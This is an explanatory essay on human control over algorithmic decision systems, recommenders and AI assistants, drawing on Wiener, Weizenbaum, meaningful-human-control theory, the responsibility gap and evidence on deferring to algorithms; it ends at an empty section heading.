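# Human control over algorithmic decisions: deference, influence on belief, and public deliberation

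## Which algorithms make decisions, and why control over them is disputed

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for computing a result or, roughly, a computer program. Most algorithms are uncontroversial. Arguments about human control concern the ones whose results decide things that affect people, such as whether a bank lends them money, which news they see, and what advice they get.

Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) write in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* that AI already curates the news people read, moderates their online conversations, helps governments allocate resources and increasingly informs the decisions of courts, bureaucracies and electoral systems. Researchers at Stanford University found that 45 per cent of the US federal agencies they studied had experimented with AI and machine-learning tools by 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared. Critics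 and defenders of these systems disagree about whether people still control them, and often about what control would mean.

### Decision systems, recommender systems and assistants

A decision system is software that scores or classifies people or cases as the basis for a decision about them. In lending, for example, the software compares an applicant's income, debts and repayment record with patterns it has extracted from the records of past borrowers, and computes a score for how likely the applicant is to default. Either a bank employee reads the score and decides, or the program applies a cut-off without an employee reviewing the case.

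The law professor Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) treats the bank employee's decision as partly automatic and a spam filter's as fully automatic. He thinks the distinction matters less than it seems to. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, he warns that the person at the end of the process may lack the time, context or skill to do more than rubber-stamp what the computer has prepared. Governments run such systems on a large scale. The US Department of Homeland Security has used software called ATLAS to scan more than 16.5 million records of naturalised Americans for signs of fraud or security risks. The software flagged about 124,000 of them for immigration officers to review by hand, with a view to revoking citizenship.

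A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what each user sees, usually by predicting how the user will respond. A news app, for example, uses a record of what a reader has opened, skipped or lingered over to estimate their response to each article available that morning, such as the chance of a click, and orders the articles accordingly. In an essay in Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency*, Raymond Perrault, a computer scientist who long directed the AI centre at the research institute SRI, counts recommender systems among those that operate with complete autonomy, because no editor checks each reader's list. The reader still chooses what to open, but the futurist Jamais Cascio, in another of the essays, points out that people can have full control over which option they take while a system limits the options. He thinks the loss is minor so long as people can choose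 something the system doesn't offer, and serious where they cannot or do not know that they can.

An assistant is a conversational AI system that answers, advises or writes for a user. For example, a tenant might type in a clause from a lease and ask whether it is normal. A language model, which is software that has extracted statistical patterns from an enormous body of text, takes the question and the conversation so far and computes a likely continuation one fragment of a word at a time. Its developers have usually trained it further on which answers people prefer. The tenant gets one answer in ordinary sentences, usually with reasons, rather than a score or a list to pick from, and may or may not act on it. Some assistants can also carry out steps themselves, such as sending the email to the landlord.

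Whether a tool counts as a decision system depends more on how it is used than on the software itself. For example, a caseworker turns an AI assistant into a decision system by pasting in a claimant's file and asking whether the claim looks sound.

### Objectives and proxies

Each of these systems has an objective, a measurable quantity that its builders set it to increase or reduce. Someone chooses that quantity, and it can differ from the system's intended purpose.

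Suppose the owners of the news app want to show readers what they will value. Server logs record clicks but not value, so the engineers train the software to predict clicks and to order articles by the predicted chance of one. Clicks are a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure. Most of the time the two go together, since people tend to open what interests them. But suppose the software predicts a 12 per cent chance that a tenant will click on an article with a teasing headline about a celebrity divorce, and a 4 per cent chance that she will click on one explaining a change in the rent law. It will put the divorce article first, even though, if asked the next day, she would say that the rent article was worth ten of the other.

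The software is working properly, and both predictions may be accurate. A better predictor of clicks would put the divorce first with more confidence, so somebody has to change what the software predicts rather than give it more data. The owners may not want this change. If they mainly want advertising revenue, clicks serve that purpose well, and the mismatch is between their purpose and the reader's.

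Decision systems have the same gap. Drawing on work by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, Zuiderveen Borgesius imagines an employer who wants software to pick out good job applicants. The employer has to define "good" as something a computer can measure, such as having the highest sales or never being late. If the employer chooses punctuality, poorer employees may be at a disadvantage, because they often live further from work and traffic and late trains delay them more. If immigrants are poorer on average, the software will mark them down, even when they outperform their colleagues at everything else. By contrast, people roughly agree on which messages are spam, which probably explains why spam filters cause so little argument.

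In the 1980s, a British medical school had far more applicants than places, so it developed a program to sort applications, using admission files from earlier years as examples. The program reproduced the choices of the earlier selectors, who had apparently favoured men and disfavoured people from immigrant families. The school presumably wanted to find good doctors, but without much noticing, it had made agreement with past selectors the program's objective.

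Experts can more or less work out the right objective for a spam filter. But for systems that help to govern a society, Pournaras and colleagues point out that there is no established science for choosing which goal to optimise, and they think any single measure grossly oversimplifies.

### The warnings of Wiener and Weizenbaum

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), described the gap between the objective a machine is given and the purpose people intend it to serve in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He began by disputing the belief that machines must always remain subject to their makers because nothing comes out of them except what people have put in.

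Wiener's counterexample was a program that played checkers. The simplest game-playing machine gives fixed weights to factors such as pieces won and freedom of movement, and plays the move with the highest total. A learning machine periodically reviews the record of past games and computes which weights would have fitted best with winning. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such machines were markedly better at checkers than their programmers. The programmer had supplied the factors and the rule for learning, but no longer knew what the weights would be or how the machine would play.

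Wiener drew two conclusions, neither of which requires a machine that is cleverer than people. The first is that a person may be able in principle to understand everything a machine does, but understand it too late to matter. The second is that the power to stop a machine is not enough without the information that it is time to stop it. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he gets no signals about the position of his limbs.

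Wiener's other conclusion is that people who start a machine they cannot effectively interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". An owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learns from war games with badly drawn rules for victory may choose a policy that wins on points but destroys the country.

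Wiener's rule applies where the action is too fast and too irrevocable for people to step in. A loan refusal that a bank clerk can reverse the next week does not meet that condition. A recommender system comes closer because, although each list is trivial, no staff could watch millions of lists as the software reorders them. Wiener also did not expect machines to free people from thinking. In his later book *God & Golem, Inc.*, which The Marginalian (2019) excerpts, he predicted an ever harder struggle against the limits of human intelligence, "not a comfortable hammock".

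Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, came to the subject through a program of his own. In the mid-1960s he wrote ELIZA, which held typed conversations in English. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, parodied the kind of psychotherapist who mostly hands the patient's words back as questions. The program looked for keywords, ranked them and applied a stock rule to the winner, so that a sentence containing "everybody" might draw the reply "Who in particular are you thinking of". There was little more to it. Yet people quickly became emotionally involved with the program, and their reaction startled Weizenbaum, as *The Limits of Computation*, an essay on him and ELIZA, recounts. Some of his colleagues foresaw cheap automated therapy for everyone, according to The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?*

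Weizenbaum (1972), in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, cited Wiener's paper and applied its argument to programs used by governments. A user who thinks the mathematics program Mathlab has given a wrong answer is, programming errors aside, disagreeing with a mathematical theory, and can argue with that theory. Many of the programs that governments and armies relied on had no such theory behind them. Teams of programmers had combined techniques until the result worked. Weizenbaum's examples included the systems that selected targets in Vietnam. In a passage quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, he wrote that with such programs no human is any longer responsible for "what the machine says", and that anyone who wants to challenge it has nothing to argue against. A credit score derived from past loans is closer to these programs than to Mathlab, because it rests on correlations rather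 than on a theory of why people repay.

His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) went further, arguing that nobody should give computers the task of making judicial decisions. He accepted that they might reach correct decisions in some cases, but objected that they would decide "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

Weizenbaum makes two arguments for this in the book. The weaker is that because nobody yet knows how to make computers wise, nobody should yet give them "tasks that demand wisdom", a line quoted in The New Republic. That argument would no longer hold if somebody found out how. The stronger is that however intelligent machines become, "there are some acts of thought that ought to be attempted only by humans", a passage quoted in Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025).

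John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, reviewed Weizenbaum's book harshly and took it to claim that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, denied this. He saw no way to put a bound on machine intelligence, and his point was about tasks that computers should not do. Their real disagreement was over automated psychotherapy. McCarthy saw no objection to it if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what it does to the patient. He feared that a patient whose therapist was a machine would come to see himself as a mere object. Better machines would not weaken this argument, but it depends on a prediction about how people would come to see themselves, which Weizenbaum offered as a belief, without evidence from patients.

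### Who decides, who sets the objective, who directs

Much of the confusion about control comes from treating three questions as one: who decides a given case, who sets the system's objective, and who directs the society in which people use such systems. The answers can be quite different, even in one benefits office.

Suppose the office uses software to flag claims for investigation, and a caseworker reads each flagged file and can clear the claimant. This is oversight, a person's task of checking a system's outputs with the power to change or stop them. A caseworker who passes along every flag unread still formally decides each case, but the office is now practicing deference, which means adopting a system's output as one's own decision or belief without weighing the case oneself.

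Even a diligent caseworker does not choose what the software looks for. It may look for overpayments, but it could just as easily look for people who have never claimed money the state owes them. A manager made that choice, or perhaps the vendor did. Zuiderveen Borgesius observes that an organisation may deploy a system for which others have already made many of the important choices.

In a democracy, the legislature, and ultimately voters, should decide whether the state scores claimants at all and how a claimant can appeal. Legitimacy, the right to exercise power over people, does not depend on how accurate a system is. A system that is right nearly every time still lacks legitimacy if nobody with authority approved it, and a parliament can properly authorise one that predicts badly.

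People who argue about control often answer one of these questions and believe they have dealt with the rest. In the Pew Research Center essays, Perrault argues that human control becomes more important as errors become more likely and their consequences worse. This is a sensible rule for individual cases, but a person can make the final decision in every case and still be working towards an objective that serves somebody else. Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster, focuses entirely on the objective, arguing that AI systems will always work for someone other than the user. He writes that a ride-hailing company's algorithms could in theory work for passengers and drivers, but instead they calculate how far fares can rise before the company loses the customer. The researcher danah boyd focuses on who has power over whom, and who can shape technology to keep it that way.

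Marcus Foth, one of the people Pew canvassed, thinks that, given the problems facing humanity and the planet, it would be good if the people now in charge no longer controlled decision-making by 2035. Opinions like his are no guide to what will happen, but they show that "keeping humans in control" is not a neutral phrase, because it leaves open which humans.

Pournaras and colleagues hold that AI is already so embedded in public institutions that the question is no longer whether to engage with it, but how and on whose terms. That is probably realistic for recommender systems and assistants, but it drops the question Weizenbaum most wanted people to keep asking, which was "Do we need these things?" He complained in 1972 that technology replaces this simple man's question with the question of what will make the things safe, and that whoever dictates the questions largely determines the answers.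 A benefits office that has not yet bought scoring software can still ask whether it needs it.

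## What it means for a person to control an algorithm

In the sense that matters for responsibility, a person controls a system when it would act differently if she had good reason to want something different, and when she understands it well enough to answer for what it does. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) develops roughly this account for weapons and begins to extend it to self-driving cars. A caseworker who can clear a flagged claimant has authority over that decision, but this alone does not give her control of the system that flagged the claimant.

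Causing an outcome takes much less than controlling it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow the example of a soldier whose only task is to push a button by reflex when a light goes on. Nothing happens unless he pushes the button, but he would push it no matter who was standing at the target. They compare such systems to a person acting under the influence of a powerful drug, whose mind causes the behaviour without reasons guiding it.

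The power to stop a machine is also not enough for control. As Wiener saw, the person who has that power must know when to use it, and sometimes stopping the machine is a mistake. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the operators relied on a misleading reading, concluded that too much water was flowing, and shut off the emergency pumps that had started automatically. More than a third of the uranium core melted (Elish 2019, *Moral Crumple Zones*).

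Understanding a system does not by itself give a person control over it. An outside auditor may know exactly why a bank's software rejects self-employed applicants but have no means of changing it. Control also requires only a fairly modest understanding. A driver needs to know what her car will do when she brakes on ice, but not the chemistry of the brake pads.

A person can be blamed for an algorithm's decision whether or not they controlled it, because other people decide whom to blame. For decades, a US aviation regulation has made the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, however much of the flying the autopilot does.

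### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Engineers and regulators usually describe a person's role by her position relative to a "loop", the repeating cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. A human is in the loop if the system cannot act until she approves each decision. She is on the loop if the system acts by itself while she watches and can step in. She is in command if she decides whether, when and for what purpose to use the system, though she may never see an individual case. Amazon reportedly requires its senior software engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes from junior colleagues, which puts the senior engineers in the loop (The Straits Times, *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*).

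These labels leave out most of what determines whether a person has control. "In the loop" does not specify how long she has to decide, what information she can see, or whether her manager would tolerate a refusal. "On the loop" does not specify whether she would notice a problem in time, and experiments on oversight suggest that people often don't. Someone "in command" may choose a sensible purpose for the system and never learn how the system pursued it.

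Military lawyers and ethicists have argued about how close a person needs to be to an attack to control it. Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, holds that a human operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda thinks it can be enough for commanders to follow NATO's targeting procedures when they decide to deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly agree with Roorda, since a person can control an event from far away and well in advance. But they doubt that following procedure is sufficient, because a commander can have an official duty to assess a weapon without being able to do it. Before launching an autonomous drone, for example, a general would have to judge its accuracy, its ability to comply with the laws of war in that particular place, its resistance to hacking, and whether her staff could switch it off in time.

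The labels fit even less well when an assistant acts for its user. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine the head of a research group whose AI agent sorts her mail, drafts replies, schedules meetings and turns down minor requests, handling dozens of items an hour. If she approves each step, she might as well do the work herself, but if she only checks the general pattern occasionally, she will miss the one message that gave a journalist an unpublished result. They propose that she exercise most of her control beforehand, by writing down the rules and values the agent must follow and when it must stop and ask her. Afterwards she inspects the logs and revises the rules. Other researchers have started calling this position "over the loop". This approach depends heavily on how well she can foresee what will matter.

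### From guidance control to tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took their account from the philosophy of free will. In their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza wanted to explain how people can be responsible for their actions even if every action has prior causes. They answered that responsibility requires "guidance control", which sets two conditions for the process that produces the action.

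The process must be moderately responsive to reasons, meaning that across a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, it lets the person recognise strong reasons for or against acting and act on them. An agoraphobic who sees someone in the street needing rescue may accept that he ought to go out, yet be unable to. People excuse him because his process lets him recognise the reason but not act on it.

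The process must also be the person's own. She has to see, on good evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that others may fairly praise or resent her for them. Brainwashing and subliminal persuasion do not meet this condition, because the behaviour they produce responds to somebody else's reasons. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has made the toss her own method, so she cannot blame it for the result.

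Fischer and Ravizza were thinking of processes inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat machines as part of the process by which people act, and ask the same two questions about the people and machines together.

Responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. An idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge makes this more precise. A thermometer tracks the temperature because it would show a different number if the room were warmer. In the same way, a targeting system tracks the presence of children if it would register them when they were present and would not register them when they were absent. It must also track its users' reasons. If the facts gave the commander a reason to call off the attack, the system's behaviour would have to change to match.

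A good record does not show that a system passes the test, because the test concerns cases that have not happened. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that distinguishes wolves from huskies in photographs with excellent results. It does this by detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. It would therefore label a husky in snow as a wolf. No system responds perfectly, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people must set a reasonable threshold for each purpose.

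Ownership becomes the tracing condition, which requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. She must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. The word "tracing" comes from cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink when he knew he would be driving.

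A single person has to meet both parts of this condition. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its weaknesses well but assume that commanders will take responsibility for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Then nobody is in a position to prevent a mistake, even though everyone means well. The same could happen in a benefits office if the software vendor knows the error rate but the manager has never asked for it.

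Control requires both conditions, but they don't guarantee a good result. A commander who deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack, and gets the result she wanted, has the weapon under meaningful human control, which is why she is culpable.

### Four test cases

Suppose a bank clerk has ten seconds to review each loan score and always confirms the recommendation. Tracking fails for her, because the result would be the same even if an applicant's file contained a compelling reason to depart from the score. The bank's lending may still track the reasons of the credit managers who chose the cut-off, provided the score measures what they care about. Tracing probably fails for the clerk too, since she doesn't know what produces the score, but it may hold for one of those managers. Removing the clerk would not reduce human control over the lending, and might increase it,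 because a manager who believes she is checking the scores has less reason to check the software himself.

By contrast, a household thermostat that nobody watches satisfies both conditions. It tracks its owner's reasons, because she set it to 19 degrees to balance comfort against the heating bill and would have set it higher if she had cared less about the bill. She also understands what it does and would accept that a high bill was her own doing. Whether a system is under control also depends partly on where people use it. In a hospital ward, the same thermostat might fail to track the relevant reasons, because they would now include a patient's fever or distress, which it cannot respond to.

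A pilot who must take over within seconds is far more involved than the thermostat's owner but in a much worse position. In 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving two relatively junior pilots to fly the plane. One pulled back on the stick and put the plane into a stall, the loss of lift that occurs when the wings meet the air too steeply. The remedy is to lower the nose, and the other pilot was pushing forward to do so, but the controls didn't show either pilot what the other was doing. The angle then became so steep that the computer rejected the reading as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning resumed. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people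 on board.

The aircraft responded to the pilots' inputs but not to their reasons for making them, so tracking failed when they formally had the most control. Tracing is harder to judge, because the pilots surely knew they were responsible for the plane but did not understand what it was doing. Elish notes that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would look for someone involved earlier, since they hold that pilots have a duty to check beforehand that their equipment will let them do their job, and that designers have a duty to make that check possible. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) notes that how to divide responsibility between operators and designers is still debated.

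The last case is a gambler who blocks betting sites on her phone for a year with a program she cannot switch off. Tracing holds if she understood the program, because her responsibility goes back to the day she installed it. Whether tracking holds depends on which of her reasons count. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio distinguish proximal reasons, which are close to a single action, from distal ones, such as plans and values. The program does not respond to her proximal reason for betting tonight, but it does respond to her distal plan to stop. It would fail to track her reasons if it also blocked her bank's website in an emergency, because her plan gave her no reason for that. A person who binds herself in this way keeps control to the extent that she has foreseen the exceptions.

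### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

Weizenbaum complained in the 1970s that nobody was responsible any longer for what certain programs did. In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) developed a similar worry into an argument, starting from the principle that people can fairly be responsible only for what they control. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator by specifying in the manual what the machine will do. The operator is then responsible for what happens in normal use, and the manufacturer for defects. But a learning machine changes its own rules as it runs, so neither of them can predict its behaviour and no manual can specify it. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over the machine to be responsible for what it does.

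One of Matthias's examples is an office tower whose elevators learn from the building's traffic. They leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The elevators learn by trial and error, so occasional mistakes are part of how they work and not a defect. A human supervisor could not have prevented this one, because no person can direct sixteen elevators in real time. Matthias thinks that society cannot realistically give up such machines and therefore faces a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

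This argument seems too quick. The manufacturer could not have predicted that executive's wait, but it could have predicted that somebody would occasionally wait a long time, and it sold the elevators anyway. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevators without a proper warning, but treats this as a separate point. He also dismisses statistical knowledge because it offers no guarantee against errors. But people hold a drunk driver responsible for taking a risk, even though he has no idea which pedestrian he will hit.

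Tracing closes much of the gap in this way, but not all of it. If the risk was worth taking and everyone took proper care, nobody may be to blame for the harm. Matthias observes that society already shares the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance. Baum and colleagues add that a person who sets an AI agent to work owes others an explanation for what it does even when she is not at fault, because she had a chance to take precautions beforehand. This responsibility is weaker than blame, and it may be the only kind available in such cases.

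Matthias worried that nobody would deserve the blame, but the anthropologist Elish noticed that someone usually gets blamed anyway. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

At Three Mile Island, the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, and the plant's managers had ignored weeks of trouble with clogged filters. Newspapers still reported the accident mainly as human error. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that its software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian. In autonomous mode, the software also disabled the Volvo's built-in automatic braking, which would probably have stopped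 the car in time. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been looking down. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault, and the safety driver faced possible manslaughter charges when Elish was writing.

Elish does not claim that the operators were blameless, or that the blame always falls on the operator. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave cancer patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the software and the manufacturer were blamed. The technicians had no way of seeing the malfunction, and months of inquiry had established the cause by the time the accidents became public. The few well-known accidents Elish discusses can't show how common moral crumple zones are, but they do show how a human in the loop can be useful to a company even when that person controls nothing.

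### Two objections

Some critics object that tracking and tracing are hard to measure. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) objects that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's 2018 account does not make clear whether control is all-or-nothing or a matter of degree. They probably mean that control comes in degrees, with a threshold that varies by purpose, since they write of enhancing control and of setting a sufficient level of responsiveness. Even on this reading, someone still has to measure how much control there is.

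Researchers have begun to study this kind of control in cars. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024) describes earlier work that divides a driver's reasons into levels, so that researchers can check each one separately. The highest level covers moral reasons, such as obeying traffic rules, followed by going home, overtaking and finally steering. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), George, Suryana and colleagues put 24 people in a driving simulator with a car that partly steered itself. In every automated trial, the car failed to detect a motorcyclist, gave no warning, and would have hit him unless the driver intervened. Afterwards the drivers rated statements about control, responsibility and mutual understanding on a scale from 1 to 10. The harder the driver and the automation pushed the steering wheel against each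 other, the less the driver felt that the car had understood her intentions.

George and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because their drivers were all young students and researchers from one university. The ratings also measure how much control people feel they have, and someone can feel in control of a system that doesn't respond to her. Engineers can still use the approach. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests asking the users of a programming agent what they believe it may modify and when they think it needs approval, then comparing their answers with logs of what it did.

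Tracking should be easier to test in a decision system than in a car. A bank can take a real application, change one fact that ought to matter, and see whether the score changes. It can then do the same with a fact that ought not to matter. However, someone has to decide which facts ought to matter.

The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons a system should follow when the people around it have conflicting ones, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge. Their definition requires only that the reasons be human and relevant, and these may be the reasons of designers, programmers or legislators rather than of the person using the system. A news app that orders articles by predicted clicks may track its owners' interest in advertising revenue very closely, and its engineers may understand it perfectly and accept responsibility for it. The app could then count as under meaningful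 human control, even though its readers have hardly any control over it.

Defenders can fairly reply that the word "relevant" rules this out if the readers' reasons ought to count. But this makes the account less neutral than it looks, because two people could agree on every fact about the app and still disagree about whether it is under control. With self-driving cars the conflict is manageable, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can point to traffic rules that a public authority has already set and that override an individual driver's preferences. No comparably detailed code covers how a news app should weigh a reader's interests against an advertiser's, and writing one would be a task for the public rather than the app's engineers.

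## The argument for deferring to algorithms that decide better

People give up control over decisions for good reasons all the time. Patients take the dose that a pharmacist measures out, and airline passengers don't ask to check the pilot's fuel calculations. Some defenders of algorithmic decisions see no reason to treat software differently once it has the better record. In its strongest form, their argument has four premises:

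1. In some domain, an algorithm decides better than people do by a given standard.
2. That standard is the right one for the domain.
3. People cannot reliably tell in which cases the algorithm is wrong.
4. People should use whichever procedure is most likely to decide well.

The conclusion is that within that domain people should follow the algorithm every time, even when a particular decision looks wrong to them.

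Simple arithmetic supports the ban on overrides. Suppose the software in a benefits office decides 1,000 claims and gets 100 of them wrong. A caseworker overrides 150 of its decisions, correcting 50 errors but replacing 100 right decisions with wrong ones. The office now makes 150 mistakes instead of 100. If every decision is a yes or a no and all mistakes are equally bad, her overrides help only when the software was wrong in more than half of the cases she picked. She can be less accurate than the software overall and still improve on its decisions, but only if she is good at finding its mistakes.

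### Raz's account of authority

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz tried to explain how it can be reasonable to subject one's will to somebody else's. On his "service conception", an authority is justified when it helps people do what they already have reason to do. More exactly, the "normal justification thesis" is that a person should accept an authority's directives if she would probably act better on the reasons that apply to her by following them than by working things out herself. Raz (2006) revised and defended the service conception in *The Problem of Authority*.

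Raz's standard example is an arbitrator. Two business partners take a dispute to her, and she weighs the considerations they have been arguing about. Her ruling then replaces those considerations. A partner who treats the ruling as one more consideration to weigh has missed the purpose of going to an arbitrator.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, describes the equivalent position for AI, which he calls AI preemptionism. On this view, if a system is reliably more accurate than its user, its output should replace her own reasons for belief, because mixing the two risks lowering her accuracy. Lange rejects this position but thinks it has considerable appeal, especially for someone who knows little about the subject.

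Raz's account justifies authority only person by person and subject by subject, so an expert pharmacologist might have no reason to defer to the government about the safety of drugs, though she should obey its traffic rules. Raz also added an independence condition, which excludes matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Choosing a spouse is a plausible example. Anyone who uses his account to defend deferring to an algorithm therefore has to show that the decision isn't one of these. Some philosophers doubt that his test is enough even for governments. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority*, for instance, denies that it captures what makes a democratic authority legitimate.

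### Formulas, bail and driverless cars

The evidence that algorithms can decide better than people is older than modern AI. In 1954, the American clinical psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which reviewed about twenty studies of predictions such as whether students would do well or parolees would reoffend. Each study compared the judgement of professionals with a formula or table that combined a few facts in a fixed way. The formula or table did at least as well as the professionals in nearly all of the studies.

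In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, William Grove and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 comparisons of predictions made by formulas and by professionals. The formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, while the professionals were substantially better in only 6 to 16 per cent. In many studies the two did about equally well, so this is evidence of a modest but widespread advantage. One likely reason is that a formula always produces the same prediction from the same facts, whereas a tired psychologist may not.

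Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) tested a modern version of the idea in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. At the time of the study, state law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court. The researchers had records of about 758,000 defendants from 2008 to 2013. They trained software on part of this data to predict missed court dates from the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, then tested it on other cases.

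The judges had released almost half of the defendants whom the software put in the riskiest 1 per cent, and more than half of those released then failed to appear in court. In a simulation, following the software's ranking either cut missed court dates by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing missed court dates. These gains are large, but no court had used the software to achieve them.

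Kristofer Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them employees of the driverless taxi company Waymo, analysed 56.7 million miles that its cars had driven with nobody at the wheel on real streets in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They compared the cars' crash rates with estimated rates for human drivers in the same areas. In the peer-reviewed results, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, the cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes involving suspected serious injury or death, and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

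Waymo has a stake in these results, and they don't establish how often its cars kill people. The United States has a little over one traffic death per hundred million miles driven, so 56.7 million miles is too few to measure a difference in deaths. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so on Raz's person-by-person test, a sober and careful driver has less reason to hand over the wheel than these figures suggest. But a city deciding which cars to allow on its streets has to plan for the drivers it has, so the average is the right comparison for that decision.

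### Missing outcomes and missing values

In the bail study, nobody could know whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court, so the software's predictions were based only on defendants whom judges released. If judges jailed some people because of something that wasn't in the file, such as a threatening manner, the defendants they released would be safer than their records suggest. The software would then underestimate the risk of releasing jailed defendants with similar records.

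Kleinberg and colleagues avoided part of this problem. Some judges are much more lenient than others, though court scheduling gives them roughly similar mixes of cases. The researchers started with the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were known, and simulated jailing those the software ranked as riskiest until the release rate matched that of stricter judges. The software's choices would have prevented more missed court dates than the stricter judges' choices did. This comparison doesn't require guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, because it only removes people from the released group.

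The study does not test what happens when the software releases people whom every judge would have jailed. The 41.9 per cent figure depends on such releases, so the researchers had to estimate their outcomes from released defendants with similar records. A defender of deference can reply that courts could check these estimates by releasing a few more people at a time and seeing who returns. That seems like a good answer, but it supports a cautious trial before anyone defers to the software.

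A second worry is that the software may accurately predict the wrong outcome. Defendants who miss a court date include people who fled the state and people whose bus was late. The measure also omits the harm jail does to innocent defendants, who may lose a job or an apartment before trial. Kleinberg and colleagues anticipated some of this and checked whether the gains came at the expense of other goals. They found that the software could also reduce violent crime and racial disparities in jailing.

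Defenders can add that judges have objectives too, which they rarely state and may not apply consistently. With software, someone at least has to write the objective down, where critics can find it. This is an advantage, but a written objective can still be wrong. The bail software can reduce missed court dates or the number of people in jail, and even perfect predictions wouldn't determine how to weigh one against the other. Driverless cars raise this problem much less, because almost everyone agrees that fewer people should get hurt.

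### Whether people can find the errors

Meehl himself described the best case for overriding a formula. Suppose a formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will go to the cinema on Friday. Anyone who knows that he broke his leg that morning should ignore the prediction. Broken legs are too rare to show up in the data, so the formula doesn't account for them, but their effect is obvious.

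Such cases show that people can sometimes tell when an algorithm is wrong, but the argument for deference depends only on the claim that they can't do so reliably. Meehl worried that professionals see exceptions too readily. A judge may think that a defendant's remorse makes him an exception, when remorseful defendants miss court just as often as others.

Raz distinguished clear mistakes from large ones. If someone adds up thirty whole numbers and gets a total that ends in a half, anyone can see that the total is wrong, even if it is off by only a half. But a total that is off by thousands may look reasonable until somebody repeats the calculation. People can correct an authority's clear mistakes without redoing its work, but if they have to reconsider the whole case to find a mistake, they give up the benefit of having an authority.

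Lange's alternative to preemptionism tries to account for clear mistakes. He would have users defer to a proven system by default, but withhold or revisit that deference when the question falls outside the system's validated domain, when there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or when the user has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider. He worries that without such checks, users will mistake a good record for infallibility. AI systems often don't show hesitation or give reasons that users can examine, so they provide fewer signs of a possible mistake than a human expert would.

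A defender of deference can accept most of this. A hospital can decide in advance that doctors must not use its scan-reading software on children if nobody has tested it on them, so no doctor has to make an exception on the day. The dispute is about independent evidence, because the user decides for herself whether she has found a broken leg. Whether people make that judgement well enough to help is a factual question that depends on evidence about how they override algorithms.

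### Stable and unstable worlds

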